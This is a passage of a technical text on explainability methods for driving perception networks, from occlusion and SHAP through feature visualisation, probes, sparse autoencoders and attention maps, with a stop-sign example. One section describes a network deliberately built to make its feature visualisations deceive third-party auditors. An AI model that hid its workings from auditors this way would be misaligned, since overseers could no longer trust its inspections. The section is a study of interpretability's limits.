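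The map depends on the size of the square. A small square may leave enough of the sign visible to keep the score high, while a large one covers the sign and its post together. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes between 10 and 90 pixels and judged from the maps' appearance that 35 was a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

Occlusion always removes one area from an otherwise complete image. In the colour-and-shape example, removing the colour lowers the score by 0.4 and removing the shape lowers it by 0.7. These drops add up to 1.1, more than the whole score. Occlusion can also understate importance, which is worse for safety work. If the lettering and the octagon are each enough for a score of 0.9, hiding only one of them changes nothing, so the map shows both as irrelevant. Finding such substitutes requires removing several parts at once.

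### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removed random groups of parts and fitted a simple model to the resulting scores. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the network on every copy. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros records which superpixels a copy $z$ still contains. LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

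$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $f(z)$ is the network's score for the copy and $D$ is its distance from the original image $x$. Copies with little missing therefore count most. LIME also limits how many superpixels may have a non-zero coefficient, to keep the explanation readable. The coefficients are the attributions.

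In the colour-and-shape example, suppose the complete sign has weight 1, the two versions with one feature missing have weight 0.5 each, and the empty version has weight 0.2. The best linear fit is 0.34 for colour, 0.64 for shape and a constant of −0.1, which predicts 0.88 for the complete sign instead of 0.9. The prediction is off because colour and shape together contribute more than the sum of their separate effects, which a linear formula cannot express. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a strongly non-linear network may have no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies, and an engineer who submits a LIME map as evidence should report that measurement with it.

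Superpixels limit what LIME can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of superpixels can explain why a network classifies sepia photographs as "retro". Similarly, the colour and shape of a stop sign occupy the same pixels, so greying out patches cannot separate them. Ribeiro and colleagues also call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

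LIME can still expose a spurious feature. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", a word unrelated to either subject. It appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Like the stop line beside the sign, the word was a spurious feature, and the classifier's reliance on it could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

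### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) needs neither superpixels nor a fitted model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start from a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 0 or 1 at random. They enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, shift it by a random amount and crop it. Multiplying the image by this mask $M$ dims some areas towards black. After running the network on $N$ masked images, they average the masks, weighted by score:

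$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $\lambda$ is a pixel and $M_i(\lambda)$ is the value of mask $i$ at that pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing, the formula gives the mean score over all masks that keep the pixel. The four scores of the example give (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55 for colour and (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7 for shape. A feature that the network ignores gets 0.4, the mean over all four versions, so a value of 0.3 would mean the feature counts against the class. Without the reference value of 0.4, a reader cannot tell irrelevant areas from those that count against the class.

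The grid is coarse because switching single pixels on and off could itself disturb the score and would allow far too many possible masks. Even 49 cells allow more than 500 trillion masks, so a RISE map is an estimate from a small sample. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, another common image network. They show some maps with background noise, which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks, although *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey, describes RISE maps as smooth and noise-free.

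*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Object Detection in the Automotive Sector* (Siganos, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that applies RISE to classifiers of dangerous vehicles and traffic lights. RISE requires a network that gives one score per class, which these classifiers do but a detector does not.

### D-RISE

When a mask covers part of the scene, a detector produces a new set of boxes, and none of them need coincide with the original one. For D-RISE, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, replaced the class score with a measure of how closely a new box $j$ matches the target box $t$:

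$$s(t,j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\; \cdot\; \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\; \cdot\; O_j$$

The first factor, intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second is the cosine similarity between their lists of class probabilities $P$. The third is the new box's objectness, the detector's estimated probability that the box contains any object. D-RISE omits this factor for detectors that have no objectness output.

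Suppose the target is a 40-by-40-pixel stop sign, and under one mask the detector proposes a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The overlap is 1,200 pixels and the combined area 2,000, so the first factor is 0.6. If the box's probabilities are 0.6 for "stop sign", 0.3 for "speed limit" and 0.1 for "no entry", and the target assigns all its probability to "stop sign", the cosine similarity is 0.88. With an objectness of 0.9, the product is 0.48. A second box fits the sign better, with a first factor of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.95, but its probabilities are only 0.1 for "stop sign" and 0.85 for "speed limit", so its product is 0.10. D-RISE keeps the highest product, so this mask gets a weight of 0.48. The saliency map is the weighted sum of all masks.

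A D-RISE map can highlight any part of the frame, including areas outside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors used ski poles to detect skis and the tap to detect a sink. D-RISE could therefore show that a detector relies on a stop line, which a Grad-CAM map drawn only from activations inside a proposed region cannot do.

They also tested D-RISE on a detector trained with a planted spurious feature, a circular marker at a corner of every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images. On unmarked images, a standard accuracy measure fell by about 13% for stop signs. When they moved the marker onto empty background, the detector could report a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map correctly highlighted the marker as the cause.

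D-RISE can also help explain why a detector missed a sign, because the engineer can draw the target box by hand. In one image, the detector missed a backpack, but the map for the hand-labelled box still highlighted the backpack's straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that in such cases the detector found relevant features and probably lost the object in a later step, such as the removal of duplicate boxes. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the detector may never have learned the necessary features.

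### Shapley values

None of the methods so far divides the score of 0.9 exactly between colour and shape. Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, do so by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. If colour comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 0.2, and shape then adds 0.7. If shape comes first, it adds 0.5, and colour then adds 0.4. The average for colour is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and for shape (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. For a set $F$ of $M$ features, the formula is

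$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before feature $i$.

| Method, applied to the four scores | Colour | Shape | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
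| LIME, with the weights above | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| RISE | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a theoretical reason for preferring Shapley values. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have the following three properties. First, the numbers, together with the network's score when every feature is missing, add up to its actual score. Second, a missing feature gets zero. Third, if the network changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, that feature's attribution does not fall.

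But the theorem assumes that $v(S)$ is already defined. A camera network cannot run on an image with parts missing, so someone has to decide what "only the features in $S$ are present" means. As with the baseline in Integrated Gradients, a different choice gives a different map.

### SHAP and the number of runs

Exact Shapley values need the score for every combination of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. With 20 superpixels, there are 1,048,576. Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, measured an average of 38.7 images per second for a YOLOv5 detector. At that speed, one exact map over 20 superpixels would take about seven and a half hours. For the 12,288 input numbers of the stop-sign patch, the number of combinations has about 3,700 digits. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes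 that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known general method avoids such growth.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced, makes two approximations. The first is to sample. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does but replaces LIME's distance weights with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete combination, which forces the model to match both scores exactly. In the example, this changes LIME's 0.34 and 0.64 to the Shapley values of 0.3 and 0.6. With many features, Kernel SHAP tries only a sample of the combinations and returns an estimate.

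The second approximation concerns the missing features. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected score given the features that remain. Computing this requires knowing how the features depend on one another. SHAP can instead treat them as independent and average the score over values of the missing features from the training data. It can simplify further by replacing each missing feature with its average value, which is exact only if the network is also linear.

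Hogan adapted Kernel SHAP to detectors, using a variant of the D-RISE similarity measure as the score. To limit the number of features, he enlarged the box by 50% and divided only that area into superpixels, assuming that distant areas contribute little. If a sign were 15 pixels across and a stop line were 40 pixels lower in the frame, the line would lie outside the enlarged box, so the map could not show whether it contributed to the detection.

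Attribution was less reliable for small objects even when the spurious feature was inside the bounding box. Hogan trained a detector on drone images with a marker at the centre of every car and checked whether the superpixel with the highest attribution covered the marker. At a minimum intersection over union of 0.5, it did so for 70% of boxes wider than 27 pixels but only 52% of smaller ones, the size range that includes a stop sign 75 metres away.

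The table lists the number of runs per image for settings in these studies. The figures for occlusion and exact Shapley values are calculated.

| Method | Setting | Network runs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 64-pixel square, steps of 8, 224-pixel image | 441 |
| LIME | Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison with RISE | 1,000 |
| RISE | VGG-16 / ResNet-50 | 4,000 / 8,000 |
| D-RISE | most of the published maps | 5,000 |
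| Exact Shapley values | 20 superpixels | 1,048,576 |

With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 seconds for another on a data-centre graphics processor. These times cover all the objects in the image, because the same masked runs are used for every detected box. A car at 50 km/h travels almost a kilometre in 70 seconds. Hardware a hundred times faster would cut the delay to 0.7 seconds, in which the car travels about 10 metres, but the car would also need that hardware for driving. Even Grad-CAM, which needs only one forward and one backward pass, ran at about 5 images per second in Hogan's tests.

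Before release, or after an accident, the delay matters much less. At 70 seconds each, 10,000 recorded images would take one processor about eight days, and the work is easy to divide among several. Even so, Hogan evaluated Kernel SHAP on only a random 10% of his drone test images because of the computation involved. If a manufacturer explains only a sample of its test images, it has to justify in the safety case how it chose them.

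### Masked images unlike anything in training

A score may fall after masking because the mask removed evidence the network was using, or because the masked image is so strange that the network responds unpredictably. Road photographs do not contain grey squares, so training does not teach the network a sensible response to them. In *RISE*, Petsiuk and colleagues describe how a classifier can label an image a balloon when only an oval region of the photograph is shown on a plain canvas, in which case the mask has created evidence that was not in the scene.

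Hogan's example of a bus seen from a drone shows the same problem in a detector. When he replaced all the bus's superpixels with the image's average colour, the detector found a completely different object. When he masked the upper part, it found an "awning-tricycle" in the wrong place. When he masked a random selection, the box hardly moved but the class changed to "truck". The class may have changed because the mask hid the pixels that identified the bus or because the flat patches looked like the side of a truck, and the attribution would be the same in either case.

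A partial check is to put the same grey square over the hedge next to the stop sign. If the score also falls, the square itself is probably disturbing the network. If it doesn't, the square may still have disturbed the network when it covered the sign, because a grey square on a post, unlike one on the hedge, resembles the back of a road sign.

Other fillings reduce the problem but have their own drawbacks. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that uses random pixels instead of grey, which avoids a uniform patch but adds texture that no real object has. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but Petsiuk and colleagues observed that a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring does not really remove the evidence.

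Inpainting uses a second model to fill the gap with a plausible background. It produces more natural images but requires an extra, often slow, computation for each masked copy. The result also depends on what the second model has learned. If almost every stop sign in its training images stood beside a stop line, it may paint the erased line back in. The score would then stay high, and the attribution would wrongly suggest that the line did not affect it.

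Conditional sampling replaces removed features with values that are likely given the rest of the input. *Explaining by Removing* lists it alongside fixed default values and independent sampling. The paper's experiments with conditional sampling required additional models to approximate how the network behaves when features are missing.

Conditional sampling can also credit a feature that the network ignores. Suppose half the training patches contain both a sign and a line and the other half contain neither, and the network outputs 1 if it sees a line and 0 otherwise. With nothing known, the expected score is 0.5. Knowing that either one is present raises it to 1, because the two always appear together. The sign and the line therefore each get a Shapley value of 0.25. Independent sampling gives the sign 0 and the line 0.5, which correctly describes the network, but to do so it tests combinations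 that the training data do not contain, such as a sign without a line.

Those combinations are the informative ones for a safety engineer, since a car can easily meet a sign without a line on the road. Resemblance to the training data is therefore the wrong standard when the data themselves are the suspected problem. Once someone suspects that the network relies on the line, they can test it on photographs of real junctions without one, which need no artificial filling. Retraining the network on masked images, as some tests of saliency maps do, would make such images part of its training data, but the attributions would then describe the retrained network instead of the original.

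### Tracked objects, radar and vehicle signals

Many networks in a car receive inputs other than pixels. A network that predicts where other road users will go may take a list of tracked objects with their positions and speeds. Processed radar data can consist of distance, relative speed and angle for each object, and the car's own sensors supply values such as steering angle and brake pressure. Ten such features have only 1,024 combinations, about a quarter of the number of runs used for a RISE map of VGG-16, so exact Shapley values are practical to compute once someone has decided how to fill in missing values. Each attribution also belongs to a named quantity, which makes it easier to compare with a written requirement.

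*You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) applied a variant of Shapley values to networks that predict trajectories, the future paths of moving people or vehicles. It divided credit for predictive performance, rather than for the output, among the inputs. In an invented example, a prediction for a pedestrian is wrong by 3.0 metres without information about her past movement or her neighbours, by 1.0 metre with her past movement alone, by 2.8 metres with the neighbours alone, and by 1.0 metre with both. Each input's credit is its average improvement when added first and when added second, so past movement gets (2.0 + 1.8)/2 = 1.9 metres and the neighbours get (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1 metres.

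The study found that existing networks trained on popular datasets did not rely on interactions between road users or other moving agents, although their developers claimed they did. Networks trained on SportVU, a dataset of tracked basketball players, where interactions matter more, did rely on them. This suggests that the training data, and not just the design of the network, determined whether it used the neighbouring agents. A claim in a safety case that a predictor accounts for interactions would need this kind of check on the deployed network. The check has to happen offline, because measuring the error requires knowing where the pedestrian actually went.

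Altered inputs can be unrealistic even when there are few features. Suppose an engineer removes the steering angle by setting it to its average, which is close to zero, while the other sensors still report that the car is turning sharply. The altered input now describes a skid. If the network was trained to recognise skids, its output may change for that reason, and the attribution for steering angle will include the response to a skid that never happened. With ten signals, the engineer can search recorded drives for similar situations and take replacement values from those. This isn't possible for a radar network that works on the raw signal, because its input is a grid of thousands of cells, much like an image.

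## Reading a network's internal activations

An attribution for a camera patch or a raw radar grid shows which regions of the input influenced the network's output, but not which features in those regions it responded to. If a saliency map highlights a whole stop sign, the detector may have responded to the octagon, the red paint, the lettering or the contrast with a dark hedge. A detector that relies on the paint may miss a faded sign, while one that relies on the shape may miss a sign covered in snow. Engineers can examine the activations in the layers between the input and the output score to distinguish between these possibilities.

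### Constructing an input that activates a unit

One way to find out what a unit responds to is to run the network on many photographs and look at those that activate the unit most. If nearly all of the stop signs in the data stand beside a stop line, these photographs will contain both and won't show which of them matters. Feature visualisation avoids this problem by constructing a new image. It usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the goal and the update step:

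$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_t^l(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_t^l(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $f_t^l(x)$ is the activation of unit $t$ in layer $l$, and $\eta$ is the step size. In the two-pixel network from the introduction, the hidden unit $h = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2)$ has slopes of 2 and −1 when it is active. From the input (0.8, 0.3), a step of size 0.1 moves the input to (1.0, 0.2) and raises the activation from 1.3 to 1.8. The search ends at (1, 0), with the first pixel white and the second black. At (0.1, 0.3) the unit is inactive and both slopes are zero, so a search that starts there never moves. In a real network the search can also stop at a local peak, so the result may depend on the starting noise.

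Without further constraints, the search mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) compares this noise to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, and describes several remedies. Blurring the image at each step removes noise but also weakens real edges. Slightly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. A generator trained on photographs gives the most realistic results but makes it unclear which details come from the network and which from the generator.

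A single image can also give too narrow an impression of what a unit responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, the first image generated for one unit had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. A search for several different images produced fur without eyes. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon similar to the fur in colour and texture, so the unit seems to respond mainly to fur-like texture.

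### When feature visualisations mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which a unit responds to feathers in photographs although its visualisation shows a doughnut. They added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The altered unit copies the activation of the real feather unit for photographs and that of a doughnut unit for synthetic images. They then used this method to scramble the visualisations of the entire last layer of an image classifier, whose accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

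Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisations are not a reliable auditing tool for a third party, such as a regulator, that did not train the model. An assessor of a car's perception network would be in that position. However, they acknowledge that deliberate deception may rarely be plausible.

They also tested an unmanipulated network. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a visualisation and a photograph of the same class differed about as much as those for two photographs of different classes. They became more similar only in the last third. The visualisation therefore reached a high activation largely by a different route through the network than the photographs did.

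Even a perfect visualisation of a unit would show only the input that activates it most. Suppose one unit computes a sign's contrast $c$, between 0 and 1, and another computes $c^{10}$. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at a contrast of 0.8, the first unit outputs 0.8 and the second about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues proved more generally that, for an arbitrary neural network, knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them does not guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest. A safety engineer needs to make this prediction for faded or partly covered signs.

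Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm claims about it. Two later methods address parts of their criticism.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of noise and penalises changes to the photograph's activations in a chosen layer. In the comparison with natural images, its images correlated more strongly with photographs of the same class than those photographs did with one another. The penalty encourages such similarity, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The method did help to interpret some errors. When a network had mistaken a barber's shop for a truck, exaggerating the evidence for "truck" made the wrinkled curtain look like the side of a truck.

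The same procedure could draw features of a school bus onto an image of an iguana that gave the network no evidence of a bus, so *Feature Accentuation* adds an attribution map to hide irrelevant changes. In a two-choice test, people predicted which image would strongly activate a feature. They were right in 58.4% of cases when accentuated images served as explanations, 55.9% with ordinary photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The advantage of 2.5 percentage points over photographs is smaller than the standard errors, which were about 5 points.

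*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until its activations are distributed like those of reference photographs, instead of maximising activation. For one network, a separate image-recognition model identified the intended class in 66.6% of *VITAL*'s images, compared with 12.9% for an earlier method and 69.1% for real photographs. Its images also did better in a study with 58 participants. These tests measure whether an image is recognisable, so they mostly concern plausibility. The reference photographs can also introduce a new error, because a stop line that appears in most of them may appear in the visualisation even if the unit does not use it. *VITAL* reduces this risk by weighting activations with layer-wise relevance propagation, whose results depend on the chosen rule.

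### Matching units to labelled concepts

Feature visualisation leaves the interpretation of the resulting image to a person. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step by comparing units with images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged the activation map to the size of the image and marked the area above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. They then measured its overlap with the area $L_c(x)$ labelled as concept $c$:

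$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the intersection over union used in D-RISE, computed from pixel totals across a dataset. If a unit marks 10,000 pixels in total, people have labelled 6,000 pixels as stop sign, and 1,500 pixels belong to both areas, the score is 1,500 divided by 14,500, or 0.10. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04, and kept only the highest-scoring concept for each unit.

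That cut-off is low. Two areas of equal size reach it if they overlap by about 8%. Other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is better suited to comparing networks than to proving that a unit detects only stop signs. Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels for units that humans could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

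The labels also depend on the dataset's vocabulary. One unit that people described as responding to horizontal lines got the label "crosswalk". If the dataset had no label for stop lines, the unit that responds to the spurious feature in the running example could likewise get a different label or none.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later applied the method to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise types of scene, using a segmentation network to supply the concept labels. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, although the training labels named only scenes. One unit overlapped with aeroplanes by just 9.0%, but a threshold on its highest activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects in new photographs with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average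 of the accuracies on the two groups. A unit can therefore carry useful information about a concept and still be wrong too often to be a safe detector on its own.

### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

Many units do not fit a single label. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern of activations across several units.

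For example, suppose a layer has two units. An octagon produces the activations (1, 1), a bicycle wheel (1, 0) and brickwork (0, 1). The first unit responds to both octagons and wheels, so neither label fits it. The next layer can still detect octagons by computing $\max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - 1)$, which is 1 for an octagon and 0 for a wheel or brickwork alone. Two units can therefore represent three features, as long as wheels and brickwork do not appear together. A bicycle leaning against a brick wall also produces (1, 1), so the next layer wrongly detects an octagon, an error that testing each object separately would not reveal.

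In this picture a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and a single unit is one possible direction. Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are more interpretable than other directions. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly. The rotated network can make the same decisions as before, but its units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Single units are thus more interpretable than random directions, but a network does not need interpretable units to be accurate. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, slightly improved accuracy but made the units considerably less interpretable.

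### Linear probes and concept vectors

Linear probes look for a concept in all the units of a layer together. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts whether the concept is present. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a test of whether the score is sensitive to the concept. For "octagon", an engineer would proceed as follows:

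1. Collect patches with octagons and patches without, matched as closely as possible in colour, background and the presence of stop lines.
2. Run the detector on them and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups and measure its accuracy on new patches. This is the probe.
4. Take the direction $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the octagons. This is the concept activation vector.
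5. For each stop-sign patch, calculate how the stop-sign score changes with a small step along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of patches for which it rises.
6. Repeat the procedure with different comparison patches and with vectors trained on random groups, to check that the result is not due to chance.

With $h_l$ as the part of the network after layer $l$, and $a_l(x)$ as the layer's activations, step 5 calculates

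$$S(x) = \nabla h_l(a_l(x)) \cdot v$$

A probe can find information that the detector does not use. Suppose the first of two units responds to octagons, the second responds to stop lines, and the score is $2a_2$. A probe can detect the octagon perfectly from the first unit even though that unit has no influence on the score. TCAV reveals this if the concept vector represents only the octagon, since the sensitivity for $v = (1, 0)$ is 0. But if most of the octagon patches also contained a stop line, the vector might be (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity would then be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for every patch, and the TCAV score would be 100%. The engineer would wrongly conclude that the detector relies on the octagon.

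TCAV counts tiny and large increases equally, and because it relies on a gradient, it is prone to saturation. Engineers can examine a concept vector by constructing an image whose activations point in its direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) did this for six concepts, including cars and boats, and found that two ways of calculating the vectors gave largely consistent images. The images could still be consistent if the patches used to calculate both vectors were flawed.

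Information that a network encodes but doesn't use can still help engineers find failures. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), an overview from the car-parts supplier Continental, gives the rule that if a pixel belongs to a head, it also belongs to a person. Engineers can use a probe to read "head" from a pedestrian detector's activations and compare the result with the detector's output. If the probe finds a head where the detector reports no person, the detector may have missed a pedestrian or the probe may be wrong, so someone has to inspect the image.

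### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires the engineer to name the concept in advance, and few people would think of testing for stop lines. Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels. An autoencoder is a second, small network trained on the activations of the network under study, whose own weights stay fixed. It converts a list of activations $a$ into a much longer list $z$ and then reconstructs the original from it:

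$$z = \max(0,\ W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d z + b_d, \qquad L = \lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

Training adjusts the two matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to reduce the loss $L$. The first part of $L$ penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries of $z$ at a time. Each entry corresponds to one column of $W_d$, which is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers use "feature" for either the entry or the direction. They normally fix the length of each column at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the second part of $L$ just by shrinking $z$ and enlarging $W_d$.

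An autoencoder with three features could learn one each for octagons, wheels and brickwork from the two units that represent them. It can reconstruct (1, 1) with a value of about 1.41 for the octagon feature, or with values of 1 for both the wheel and brickwork features. The first option has a lower penalty, but it is correct only for an octagon and wrong for the bicycle against the wall, because both scenes produce the same activations. A person still has to name each feature by looking at the images that activate it, with the same risk of a plausible mistake as for a single unit.

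Evaluations of sparse autoencoders have been mixed. Pach and colleagues reported in 2025 that they made features of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, more specific to single concepts. Changing those features could also influence the answers of a larger model that used CLIP to process images. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests to a language model, especially on data unlike the training data, and gave the method lower priority as a result. A safety engineer who already suspects a particular feature, such as the stop line, would therefore do well to start with a probe. Neither result comes from a driving network, so a manufacturer would have to evaluate the method on its own detector and check how much the detector's performance changes when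 the reconstruction replaces the original activations, since the explanation omits whatever the autoencoder loses.

### Interventions

All of these methods can find a feature that correlates with the detector's decision without influencing it. An intervention tests for this influence by changing the activation, keeping the input and the weights fixed, and measuring the effect on the output. If the output changes, the activation influenced it, at least for the tested input and the chosen change.

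In 2020, Bau and colleagues set units in the scene network to zero and measured how well it could distinguish each type of scene from all others, where guessing would give 50%. Four important units for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
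| The other 492 | 77.7% |

They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects of removing them on separate images, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance in which units were selected. Across all 365 scene types, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

Removing the 20 ski-resort units left the network barely able to recognise that type of scene, but its accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. A general accuracy test would hardly show the loss. The choice of measure also matters in an older dispute about units that are highly selective for one class. An earlier paper had reported that such units might even harm a network's performance, and warned against drawing conclusions from them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that selectivity is a reasonably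 good predictor of a unit's importance for accuracy on specific classes. For a car, accuracy on stop signs matters even if they make up a small part of the test set.

Setting an activation to zero can create a combination that never occurs on the road, as a grey square can in an image. Activation patching uses a more natural replacement, the activation from a similar image. In the running example, painting out the stop line lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.20. The engineer can run the detector on both versions, copy one channel's activations from the version without the line into the run on the original, and let the remaining layers compute the score. If the score drops to 0.35, this channel alone accounts for 0.61 of the total drop of 0.76, or about 80%.

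As with occlusion, an unchanged score does not rule the channel out, because another channel could carry the same information. A successful intervention is only a local explanation, so a claim about the whole operational design domain needs a representative set of scenes. A related problem for test coverage measures and runtime alarms based on activations is deciding which activation patterns count as normal.

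### Attention maps

The attention weights in vision transformers and some other networks look like an explanation. For each output position, an attention layer calculates a weight for every image region and uses the weights, which add up to 1, to average the regions' values. An engineer can draw the weights as a heat map without further computation. Schwalbe lists such maps among the intermediate outputs that designers can build into a perception network to make it easier to explain.

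A region's contribution to an attention layer's output is its weight multiplied by its value, so a region with a large weight can contribute little. Suppose a layer gives the sign a weight of 0.7, the stop line 0.2 and the hedge 0.1, and their values are 0.1, 4 and 0. The sign contributes 0.07 to the output and the line 0.8, but the attention map highlights the sign because it shows only the weights. Earlier layers also mix information between regions, so the value at the sign's position may describe the line beside it. A network typically has many attention layers, each with several sets of weights, and a single map combines or omits most of them.

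The debate over whether attention weights explain a network's output has mainly concerned text models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. They could also construct very different weights that led to nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had constructed these weights separately for each input, which did not show that a trained model would produce them. They added that a second explanation does not make the first one wrong, and that whether attention weights explain an output depends on what one expects of an explanation.

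A safety argument needs faithful explanations, so the effect of the actual attention weights matters more than whether other weights are possible. An engineer can test that effect by setting the attention to the stop line to zero, rescaling the remaining weights and measuring how the score changes. Attention maps from driving networks need the same test before anyone treats them as the reason for a braking decision.

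### Concept bottleneck models

Designers can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them once it is finished. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, such as "octagon", "red" and "lettering", and then calculates its final score from these predictions alone. Schwalbe includes this design among methods for safety assurance. An assessor can read the concept values for every decision, and an engineer can change "octagon" from 0 to 1 and see whether the final score responds as it should.

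The design requires concept labels for the training images, and it can reduce accuracy. If a sign's height above the road helps to identify it but is not on the list of concepts, the final step cannot use it. Koh and colleagues, who proposed the model in its current form in 2020, found that it identified bird species somewhat less accurately than an ordinary network but graded knee X-rays about as well. A longer list can limit this loss, but each added concept needs labels and testing.

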